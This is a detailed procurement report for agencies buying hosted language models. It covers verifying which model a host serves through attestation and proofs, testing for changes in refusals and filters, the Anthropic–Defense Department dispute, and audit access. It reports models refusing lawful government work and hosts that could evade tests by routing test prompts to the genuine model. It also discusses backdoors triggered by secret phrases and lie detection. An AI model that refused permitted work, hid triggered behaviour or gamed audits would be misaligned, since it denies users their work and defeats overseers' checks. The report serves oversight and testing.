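One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. But an agency can't simply run it through the caseworkers' application, because to score an answer, the tester must give the local copy everything the model read before answering, including the system prompt, the retrieved passages and any reasoning. On an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, the test raised an alarm in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of longer ones. An agency should send the test questions directly to the host's API, with reasoning switched off if possible, and ask the host for any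 text it adds.

### Closed models sold through several clouds

All of these tests need the weights. An agency that buys a closed model, such as Claude or Gemini, can't run them.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also influence the answer. When the researchers used a system prompt to tell three other models that they were Meta's Llama, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

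Speed is also a poor clue to which model is being served. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared hosts of open-weight models and found that most charged close to the official price, but their speeds varied much more. The developers' own services were not always the fastest.

An agency can learn more when several companies sell the same closed model. It can use the developer's own API as the reference, send the same prompts to that API and to the agency's cloud host on the same day, and compare the text they return. Both services should have the same system prompt, settings and reasoning level. Before comparing the two, the agency should compare repeated responses from each service to see how often the test gives a false alarm. The prompts can be invented questions, so no case files need to leave the approved cloud.

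If the answers differ, the agency has good reason to ask the host which filters, prompts and model version it uses. Testing a third seller's service can help narrow down the cause. If two of the three services agree, the agency should start with the one that differs. If all the answers match, the agency has evidence that its host serves what the developer serves, but only for the prompts it tried. Matching answers also don't rule out that the developer changed the model everywhere at once.

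Some services return summaries of a model's reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only these summaries to look for model substitution, so the buyer needs no access to the model's internals. However, the developer still controls what goes into the summaries.

### How attestation works

A provider can use attestation to offer better evidence of which model it is serving than a buyer can collect from outside. Attestation is a signed record that the hardware produces of what it has loaded. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its memory, even from the company that owns the machine.

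Cai and colleagues describe how a host could build such a service for a language model. The host starts a virtual machine inside the protected area, and the processor computes a hash, called the *measurement*, of the core of the machine's operating system and its start-up files. A start-up program, which the measurement covers, then checks the rest of the disk. The program that runs the model checks the hash of the weights before using them. It also creates a cryptographic key for connections with customers. The processor puts the measurement in a report tied to that key, and signs the report with another key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Because a language model runs mostly on graphics processors, the host has to pair an Intel or AMD processor that supports this process with a recent Nvidia graphics processor.

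The buyer's software must check that the report's signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches software whose source code someone has examined, and that the connection uses the key in the report. Without the last check, a host could show a genuine report from one machine and answer requests from another.

Attestation can work for closed models because the buyer needs to see only the hash of the weights. An agency could record the hash in March and check in September that it hasn't changed. To confirm that these are the weights of the model described in the developer's system card, the agency would also need the developer to publish that model's hash.

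### Why Cai and colleagues prefer it to statistical tests

Cai and colleagues tested several less demanding methods against hosts that were actively hiding a substitution, and found ways around all of them. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time when distinguishing a compressed model from the original, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also differed little, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scoring 78.2% on a standard knowledge test and its compressed copy scoring 77.8%. When only 20% of answers came from a compressed model, Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance.

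Comparing log probabilities was the strongest software method, but it requires a reference copy of the model, and a host can stop returning log probabilities. A host that recognises a test question can also send only that question to the genuine model. Attestation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's answers.

The team measured the cost on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, running on one Nvidia H100.

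| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

The last row matters most to a host, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token. Caseworkers would not notice an extra 11 milliseconds. The leading models are much larger and run across many processors, so these figures are only a rough guide to the overhead attestation would add for them.

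### Whom the buyer must still trust

Attestation moves much of the buyer's trust from the host to the chip manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that the buyer then depends on the manufacturer's master keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. It also notes that attestation ties a service to particular processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

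Attestation still depends on the host setting the system up correctly. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it gives no protection against a provider that controls the attestation system from end to end. An agency should verify the attestation report with separate software, or pay someone independent to do so, rather than rely on a green tick on the vendor's web page.

This may still be a good trade for a public agency. An integrator or cloud host has an ordinary financial reason to serve a cheaper model, while Intel or Nvidia would gain very little from helping it do so and would risk a great deal.

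### What the attestation covers

A vendor can truthfully call its service attested even if the attestation covers only part of the serving configuration. How much it covers depends on what runs inside the protected area and which files the host includes in the measurement.

| Layer | When the attestation covers it |
|---|---|
| Serving software | When the measurement includes it and its source code is available for inspection |
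| Weights | When the measured software checks their hash and reports it |
| Host's or developer's system prompt | When it is part of the measured files |
| Integrator's system prompt and retrieved passages | Usually not covered, because they arrive with the request |
| Filters | When they run inside a protected area and the measurement includes them |
| Router | Usually not covered, so the buyer must check the key on every connection |

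The gap in checking which model is being served is largest where the vendor's aim is privacy. Software can be proven unable to leak a caseworker's question and still load whatever weights the host gives it. An agency should ask for the hash of the weights in writing, and for a list of anything outside the protected area that can alter a request or an answer.

### Services on offer in 2026

Cohere, a Canadian developer of closed models, added this kind of protection to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider is supposed to be able to see customers' data, and that each customer gets separate capacity. Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. That promise concerns privacy, so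 an agency would still have to ask whether the attestation identifies the weights, system prompt and filters. Until the code is public, outsiders will have trouble knowing what a given measurement stands for.

Smaller companies sell attested hosting of other developers' models. One of them, Confidential AI, lists the model Kimi K3 among its products. Its paper *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that gives a machine a stored secret only after the machine has shown what it is running. A large service starts and stops machines all day, so without such a system, an agency that checked one machine would know nothing about another that handled its later requests.

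With the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, a developer could send confidential weights to a customer's own machines, where only approved and attested software could use them (Agentic AI Foundation, *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*). An agency could then run a closed model on its own servers without being able to copy it, and could refuse an update until it had tested the new version. The standard is at an early stage. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

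None of these is a service built for government. An agency that must use a government cloud should ask the cloud's operator whether it offers attestation there, and for which models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer, so that the buyer doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the provider shows that a calculation is correct without revealing private inputs, such as the model's weights.

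*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then writes the model's calculation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. Checking every equation would take too long, so the provider and verifier use a method called *sumcheck*. The verifier sends random challenges, and each round halves the number of terms in the sum that remain to be checked. A provider that cheated anywhere would almost certainly fail one of the rounds. For steps that are awkward to write as equations, the provider proves that each input and its output appear together in a table of valid pairs.

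Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one takes a lot of computation. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The computation required has fallen quickly since then.

Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. In *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) calls the release "intermediate progress". In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

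FlashProve hides the weights, so it could suit a closed model, but it isn't ready for a benefits office. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that it handles 1,024 tokens at a time, but a caseworker's request with retrieved passages might use 3,000. By default, it proves only one token of an answer. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard, and a reply the provider has cut short still passes.

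Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents. For the office whose 2,000 caseworkers send 8.8 million requests a year, that would come to about $560,000 a year, more than ten times the $52,800 assumed earlier for the service itself.

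However, the office could pick 50 past answers at random and require the provider to prove only those. If one answer in ten had come from another model, the sample would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of those answers. The 50 proofs would cost $3.20. The contract would have to treat a missing proof as a breach, and the provider would have to keep what it needed to produce the proofs.

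Sable is unsuitable for closed models because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would together leak a model's weights. Each proof is also large, at about 135 MiB, and takes 19 seconds to check.

### Proving the model that actually runs

FlashProve and Sable share a more basic limitation. Both prove what a copy of the model computed, and that copy uses only whole numbers. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently from one machine to another. The copy fairly often chooses different words from the original. In Solberg's test, Sable's copy of one model picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's copies of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

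A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and the agency would have to run its acceptance test on that version. Song points out that an honest provider that kept serving the ordinary version might be unable to produce a proof when the two versions gave different outputs.

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method commits to a record of the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but it replaces cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how well models' internal values can be told apart. Its proofs must also include some of the model's weights.

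*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses proofs to audit hosted services while keeping the weights confidential. It also highlights a billing risk: a provider that charges by the token could overstate the count, and the agency could not tell from the answer. This matters to agencies that pay for reasoning they never see.

FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, tries to prove answers from the ordinary floating-point service by checking random samples of its calculations. The provider commits to the model's weights, its hidden system prompt and the rule for choosing tokens. If someone edited the prompt without authorisation, as happened with Grok, the provider could not prove the resulting answers under the old commitment.

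At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in any answer and still pass the check. Lowering that limit to a fifth roughly triples the work the proof requires. A host that answered a whole request with a cheaper model should still fail. The prototype takes about 450 seconds on a graphics processor to produce one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

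The first version also leaves out classifiers that run separately from the model. Even if a provider could prove that each answer came from the model, the agency would not be able to tell from those proofs whether a filter had started to block some of the caseworkers' questions.

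## Changes to refusals and safety filters

A vendor can change which questions the service refuses to answer without changing the model the agency ordered. To detect such a safety change, the agency needs a separate set of test requests on subjects the service is most likely to refuse.

### How a vendor changes what a model will do

The developer can retrain the model on new examples of requests to refuse. The developer, the host or the integrator can edit a system prompt or add a classifier that checks requests or answers. A vendor can also apply a stricter policy to one account, perhaps because earlier requests looked suspicious, or send sensitive requests to another model.

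| Change | What the user sees | Clue for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A refusal in the model's own words, or a more guarded answer | The same result on every host that has the new weights |
| System prompt | Much the same as after retraining | The refusal may disappear when the tester bypasses the integrator's application |
| Input classifier | A stock message or an error, with no answer | The wording is identical every time |
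| Output classifier | An answer that stops partway or vanishes | The stopping point varies with what the model wrote |
| Account policy | A refusal for one team and an answer for another | Two accounts get different results on the same day |
| Routing | An ordinary answer, perhaps slower or in another style | The returned model name changes, if the service reports it |

OpenAI made two of these changes to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. On 2 September it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router switched models one message at a time and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active. On 3 October OpenAI updated the default GPT-5 model without changing its name. It later reported that the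 new version behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous one. An agency using ChatGPT might have welcomed both changes, but its earlier test results would no longer have applied to the service.

What the user sees also depends on whether the vendor reveals that a safeguard has acted. For example, Fable 5's safeguard against building rival models had both a hidden and a visible version.

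### Why both directions matter

A fraud investigator may need to ask how people alter bank statements, and a caseworker may need to ask for a summary of a violent partner's threats. Both requests are lawful, but a classifier could mistake either for a request for help with a crime.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude refused some prompts in 2025 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using Anthropic's general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The refusals resulted from the choice of version, not an unannounced change, but a newly tightened filter would have looked the same to CDC staff.

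Loosening a filter can harm the public. A benefits office's chatbot for claimants might then help someone track down a former partner who has moved away to escape them, or respond to a claimant's mention of suicide with a list of eligibility rules. The office is less likely to hear about these failures than about a filter that is too strict, because caseworkers complain when they can't get an answer, while a person who gets help with something harmful has no reason to report it.

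### A worked refusal test

An office could collect 400 lawful requests from its most sensitive work, such as fraud, domestic violence, drug treatment and threats against staff. It would run them when it accepts the service and again at each check, and record whether the service answered or refused each one. It would also need a rule for partial answers. For example, if a caseworker asks for a summary of threats and gets only a helpline number, the office should count that as a refusal.

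Suppose the service refused 12 of the requests in March and 28 in September.

| | Answered in September | Refused in September |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in March | 368 | 20 |
| Refused in March | 4 | 8 |

The paired test used for acceptance looks only at the 24 requests whose result changed. The McNemar statistic is

(20 − 4)² / (20 + 4) = 10.7

This is well above the threshold of 3.84. If new refusals and new answers were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 1.5 times in a thousand. Staff would then read the 24 changed cases, which would take a little over an hour at three minutes each.

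Reading them matters because the overall figures don't show which subjects were affected. The refusal rate rose only from 3% to 7%, but if 15 of the 20 new refusals came from 50 requests about domestic violence, the service has stopped answering 30% of the requests on that subject. The test can also miss changes that cancel out. If the service had newly refused ten requests and newly answered ten others, the statistic would be zero even though 20 results had changed. The office should therefore also compare the number of changed results with the number that change when it runs the accepted version twice.

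A second set should contain requests the service ought to refuse or handle with special care. If the service handled all 100 properly in March and mishandles six in September, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time. With five failures the figure is 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The office should still act on a single dangerous reply to a suicidal claimant, because that reply can do harm even if the overall failure rate hasn't changed.

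Sending 100 harmful-looking requests may cause the vendor to restrict or suspend the account. The agency should get written permission first, without revealing the requests or the dates. A separate test account would protect the caseworkers' access, but the vendor might apply a different policy to it, so some of the lawful requests should still go through the caseworkers' accounts.

### Telling a model's refusal from a filter's block

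An agency can start by checking the service's technical response, which may include a label showing why an answer stopped. Microsoft's Azure has used the label "content_filter" for answers that its filter stopped. Anthropic introduced the label "refusal" with its Claude 4 models, but applied it when a classifier had cut off the answer, so the agency has to check what each label means. An integrator's application may discard these labels and show the caseworker only "Something went wrong", so the agency should ask the integrator to keep the original label in the log.

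If there is no code, a tester can repeat the request ten times. A model usually words each refusal differently and refers to the details of the question, while a filter tends to return the same message. The tester can also change a single alarming word. If "How do claimants forge bank statements?" is refused and "How do claimants alter bank statements?" is answered, a likely cause is a filter that reacts to particular words, although a model can also be sensitive to wording.

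Sending the same request by different routes helps an agency find which layer is responsible for a refusal. If the integrator's application refuses but the host's API answers, the likely cause is the integrator's prompt or filter. If the host's API refuses but the developer's own API answers, the likely cause is the host. For an open-weight model, the agency can also send the request to its own copy. If that copy answers but the host's API refuses, the refusal probably comes from something the host has added.

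Testing can't reveal every cause of a refusal or every change to a filter. A refusal that the developer trained into a closed model can look identical to one caused by a hidden system prompt. The tester can't see how close an accepted request came to a filter's limit, so a slightly stricter limit may have no visible effect until an unusual request arrives. A classifier can also monitor prompts without affecting the answers, as one in Claude Gov does when it gives each prompt a risk score. According to the court's order, Anthropic has no access to those scores. A vendor of another service could collect such scores and use them to restrict an account later, with no warning in the answers.

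### How far refusals have moved

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. A buyer could not have inferred the direction of one model's change from the other's, even though OpenAI made both.

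The fall in the number of questions GPT-4 answered is too large to be chance. The percentages don't show how many questions changed in each direction, but with 21 answered before and 5 after, the McNemar statistic must lie between 9.8 and 16. GPT-4's refusals also became shorter and gave less explanation, which would make it harder for a user to tell them apart from a filter's stock message.

These models are long out of date, and the study used questions that a model should decline. Its figures show how far a refusal rate can move between versions, but not how often a current service refuses lawful government work. OpenAI's later figures of 77% and 91% come from a test that OpenAI wrote, based on its own definition of the intended behaviour, so an agency with other priorities might score the same answers differently.

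### The case for speed and the case for notice

Providers have good reasons to change filters quickly. If someone publishes a phrase that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, more people can use it with every hour of delay. A provider with thousands of customers can't wait for each of them to test the change. A detailed notice could also help attackers, who could learn from a list of blocked phrases which ones to avoid.

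An agency has to treat people consistently. If a filter begins to block questions about domestic violence, claimants who have suffered it may wait longer for a decision than others. Staff may also find workarounds, such as leaving the violence out of the question, and then get an answer that omits an exemption the claimant could have used. An agency that knows about the change can tell staff to handle those cases by hand.

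Most of this conflict concerns the details of a filter, which the agency rarely needs. A confidential notice to one named official could give the date of the change, the subjects it covers, whether the filter has become stricter or looser, and the share of the agency's requests likely to be affected. The agency could run its refusal test the same day. The notice would not help an attacker much, even if it leaked.

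The contract can allow later notice in emergencies. GSA's June draft kept the seven-day notice duty but allowed notice "as soon as practicable" after an unplanned change or a security emergency (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Vendors may worry that a public body will have to release the notice under freedom-of-information law. GSA's March draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential information unless the law specifically required it, which reduces that risk but does not remove it.

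With a government-specific configuration, the agency and the vendor can agree on the filters in advance. Claude Gov has only the limited monitor instead of the commercial model's real-time blocking, and its usage policy allows work such as analysing foreign intelligence. A benefits office is unlikely to get its own version of a model, but it could ask for a filter setting that suits casework and a promise that general updates won't overwrite it. The office would have to test that setting itself, and faults would take longer to discover because fewer people would be using it.

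### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The largest public dispute so far over a vendor's control of a model concerned Claude, even though it had a government-specific version. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

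On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He told its representatives that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, relying on two laws.

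The two bans were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the Department's systems or see how the Department used the model. The Department's argument that the company might interfere with a military operation therefore depended on what else Anthropic could do to a deployed model.

### What each side said about control of a deployed model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a declaration on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the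 model or shut it off before or during an operation.

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector responded in sworn declarations that once the company supplies a model to the Department or a contractor, it can't access, change or shut down the deployed copy. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers would test and approve before use.

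The government did not dispute this account. Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, discussed only the risk from model updates. The Department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government said the difference was that it no longer trusted the company.

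The evidence for Anthropic's position came from its own executives, and it prevailed in that court partly because the government offered nothing to contradict it. It also covered only the Department's deployment. On its commercial service, Anthropic can change safeguards while a model is running, as it did with Fable 5, and can retire a model so that requests fail. A civilian agency that uses Claude through an ordinary API should not rely on that evidence about military systems.

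### What evidence could settle the technical questions

Whether a vendor can shut off or alter a running model depends on who operates the machines and who has access to them. The Department could check this by reviewing access rights and network logs, recording the hash of the weights, and cutting every connection to the vendor while the model runs a set of test tasks. If the model keeps working and the hash stays the same, the vendor has no remote switch that depends on a connection. An agency that uses a model on the vendor's servers can't run this test, because cutting the connection would end its service.

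The risk from a new version is harder to rule out. Before approving a new version, the Department and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real operations and compare its answers with those of earlier models and humans. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these tests. The government produced no evidence that the tests were inadequate, and the judge noted that the government controlled when any new model went into use.

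That was a sound basis for a court ruling, but it doesn't show that the tests would catch deliberate sabotage. If a hidden fault affected one request in 10,000, a test of 300 scenarios would miss it about 97% of the time. The test would almost certainly miss a fault triggered only by a secret phrase. This uncertainty applies to any vendor's model, so it gives a buyer no reason to single out Anthropic.

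A refusal test could answer a narrower question about the restrictions trained into the model. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's observation that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, though the CDC's trouble was with the commercial model. Running the same lawful military requests on Claude Gov and rival models would show whether Claude Gov refused more of them, but no test can show whether a company would choose to sabotage a future version.

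### Two rulings and a request for a third

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also held that openly insisting on a contract term did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

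The federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can review designations under the second law, ruled the other way on 25 September by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the court responded that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

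The majority's technical point is sound, since a buyer that wants improvements has to accept new versions and the developer decides how each one behaves. But the same is true of every developer. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that the majority's reading would treat any contractor as a risk if it was willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling creates uncertainty for all commercial suppliers.

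Supporters of the Department think the uncertainty falls on the buyer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the operational risk when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". The buyer faces this risk even if the vendor cannot switch the model off, because the buyer can be held to a contract term or may have to replace the product at short notice.

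On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. For now, the second designation keeps Claude out of the Department's systems and out of contractors' work for the Department. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and GSA signed its latest agreement with Anthropic in October.

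### The GSA term on refusals

The dispute also affected civilian contracts. One week after Trump's order, GSA published its March draft, which gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman considered the term a clear response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

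The term would have been difficult to apply. The draft stated that it did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A contractor would therefore have had to switch off a filter that blocked lawful work, but could have argued that it didn't have to change a refusal the developer had trained into the model. An agency often can't tell from outside whether a refusal comes from a filter or from training. An integrator would also have been responsible for refusals by a developer whose filters it couldn't control. If a contractor had removed a filter altogether, an agency with a public chatbot might have lost protection it wanted.

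GSA removed the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June. Pullin and colleagues explain that the revised draft would let the government use the model for the purposes defined in its contract or order, and only with the commercially available features needed to fulfil that contract or order. An agency that buys a standard product on these terms should expect it to include the standard filters.

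The agency can still write a limit on refusals into its own order. It might require the service to answer at least 95% of an agreed set of lawful requests, and to properly handle every request in a separate set about suicide and violence. In the worked example, the service would have met the 95% requirement in March, when it refused 3%, and failed it in September, when it refused 7%. The parties would agree on the types of request in advance, but the agency would keep the exact wording private.

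Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to record each time a commercial model refuses a query relevant to government work, as evidence of the technical limits they face. An agency could ask its integrator for that record every month and add the refused queries to its next test.

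## What outside evaluators and regulators can see

An agency can use an integrator's record of refused queries to find problems that its own tests missed, but the record contains only questions and answers. The agency also needs information that never appears in an answer, and for that it has to rely on people with more access than a customer has.

### What questions and answers leave out

Deliberately hidden behaviour is almost impossible to find by asking a model questions. Suppose someone trained a model to give wrong advice whenever a request contained a particular sequence of four common words. With 10,000 common words to choose from, there are 10^16 possible sequences. An office that sent 40,000 requests a day, each containing a thousand sequences, would need almost 700,000 years to try them all.

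A rare accidental fault is easier to find than a deliberate one. But if it affects one request in 10,000, evaluators would still need to send about 30,000 requests and spend about 1,500 hours marking the responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Answers also reveal little about training data. If a model recites a page from a confidential manual, it very probably saw that page in training. But if it can't, the agency learns almost nothing, because models don't reproduce most of what they were trained on.

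An agency can't tell from a model's answers how long the vendor keeps its requests. A vendor that deletes a caseworker's question after a minute returns the same answer as one that keeps it for ten years. The agency could include an invented claimant with an unusual name in its requests and ask later models about that person. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the vendor had trained on the requests, but a wrong one wouldn't show that the vendor had deleted them.

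A model's answers don't show who inside the vendor can alter the service. Before May 2025, Grok's users could not have learned by questioning it that someone could change its instructions without passing xAI's code review. To find that out, an outsider needs the list of people with permission to make changes, the log of what they changed and, ideally, an interview with one of the engineers.

### The argument for deeper access

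The argument that black-box access can't support a rigorous audit goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, companies that let outsiders audit their leading models usually let them do little more than send queries.

Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they tend to miss failures that don't resemble their test questions. Auditors also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and an agency has the same problem when it tries to trace a refusal. A developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

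With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a failure, instead of guessing. They can also retrain a copy to see whether it has dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. To address developers' fear of leaks, the paper proposes letting auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights.

The paper also introduces *outside-the-box access*, which is access to information about how a company built and runs the model, such as its code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. A purchasing agency may need this more than it needs the weights, because it could not determine the company's training data, staff permissions or data retention practices even from a complete copy of the model.

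Three of the paper's 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and has an obvious interest in deeper access. That interest doesn't invalidate the argument, but not everyone draws the same conclusion. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and ask when auditors need more. Black-box tests work on any type of model, carry less risk of leaks and measure the system's actual behaviour. Cen and Alur go too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, since a provider can treat test traffic differently. But examining the answers is the right approach for a benefits office that wants to know how often caseworkers get a wrong one.

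### An experiment with different levels of access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to act as the auditor. They varied how deep each probe's access to the model was, how many queries it had and how large it was, and ran every combination 64 times.

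For the two detection tasks in the table, the score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. A *hidden layer* is one stage of the model's internal calculation.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
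| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Detect a reported answer that really belongs to another question | 1,500 small classifiers | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | None if the probe sees only the answer |
| Detect a lie | Four language models | One hidden layer adds 0.13 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

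On the lie-detection task, 3,000 transcripts with no access to hidden layers gave a score of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, the score was 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to more layers added almost nothing on average. An auditor who can't get full access may therefore get most of the benefit from a small part of that access.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lie deeper access made the results worse. An evaluator who reports that a detector is 99% accurate should therefore say which lies it was trained on. The small classifiers also took only five inputs, and the lies came from a ready-made collection rather than from a deployed service.

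The result on group differences is probably the most useful one for a benefits office. An office that wants to know whether the service treats two groups of claimants differently should pay for more test cases before it spends months negotiating for access to the model's internals. However, Goyal and colleagues defined the difference in terms of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contained the information needed to measure it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) looked for bias inside the model and often found a substantial amount where a black-box test showed little. Even if the service passes a black-box fairness test, the office can't rule out bias that would appear with differently worded questions.

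Internal access matters most when someone may be hiding something. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team limited to the API did not.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Six METR staff received company computers and desks. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal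 AI Tools* (2026) reported.

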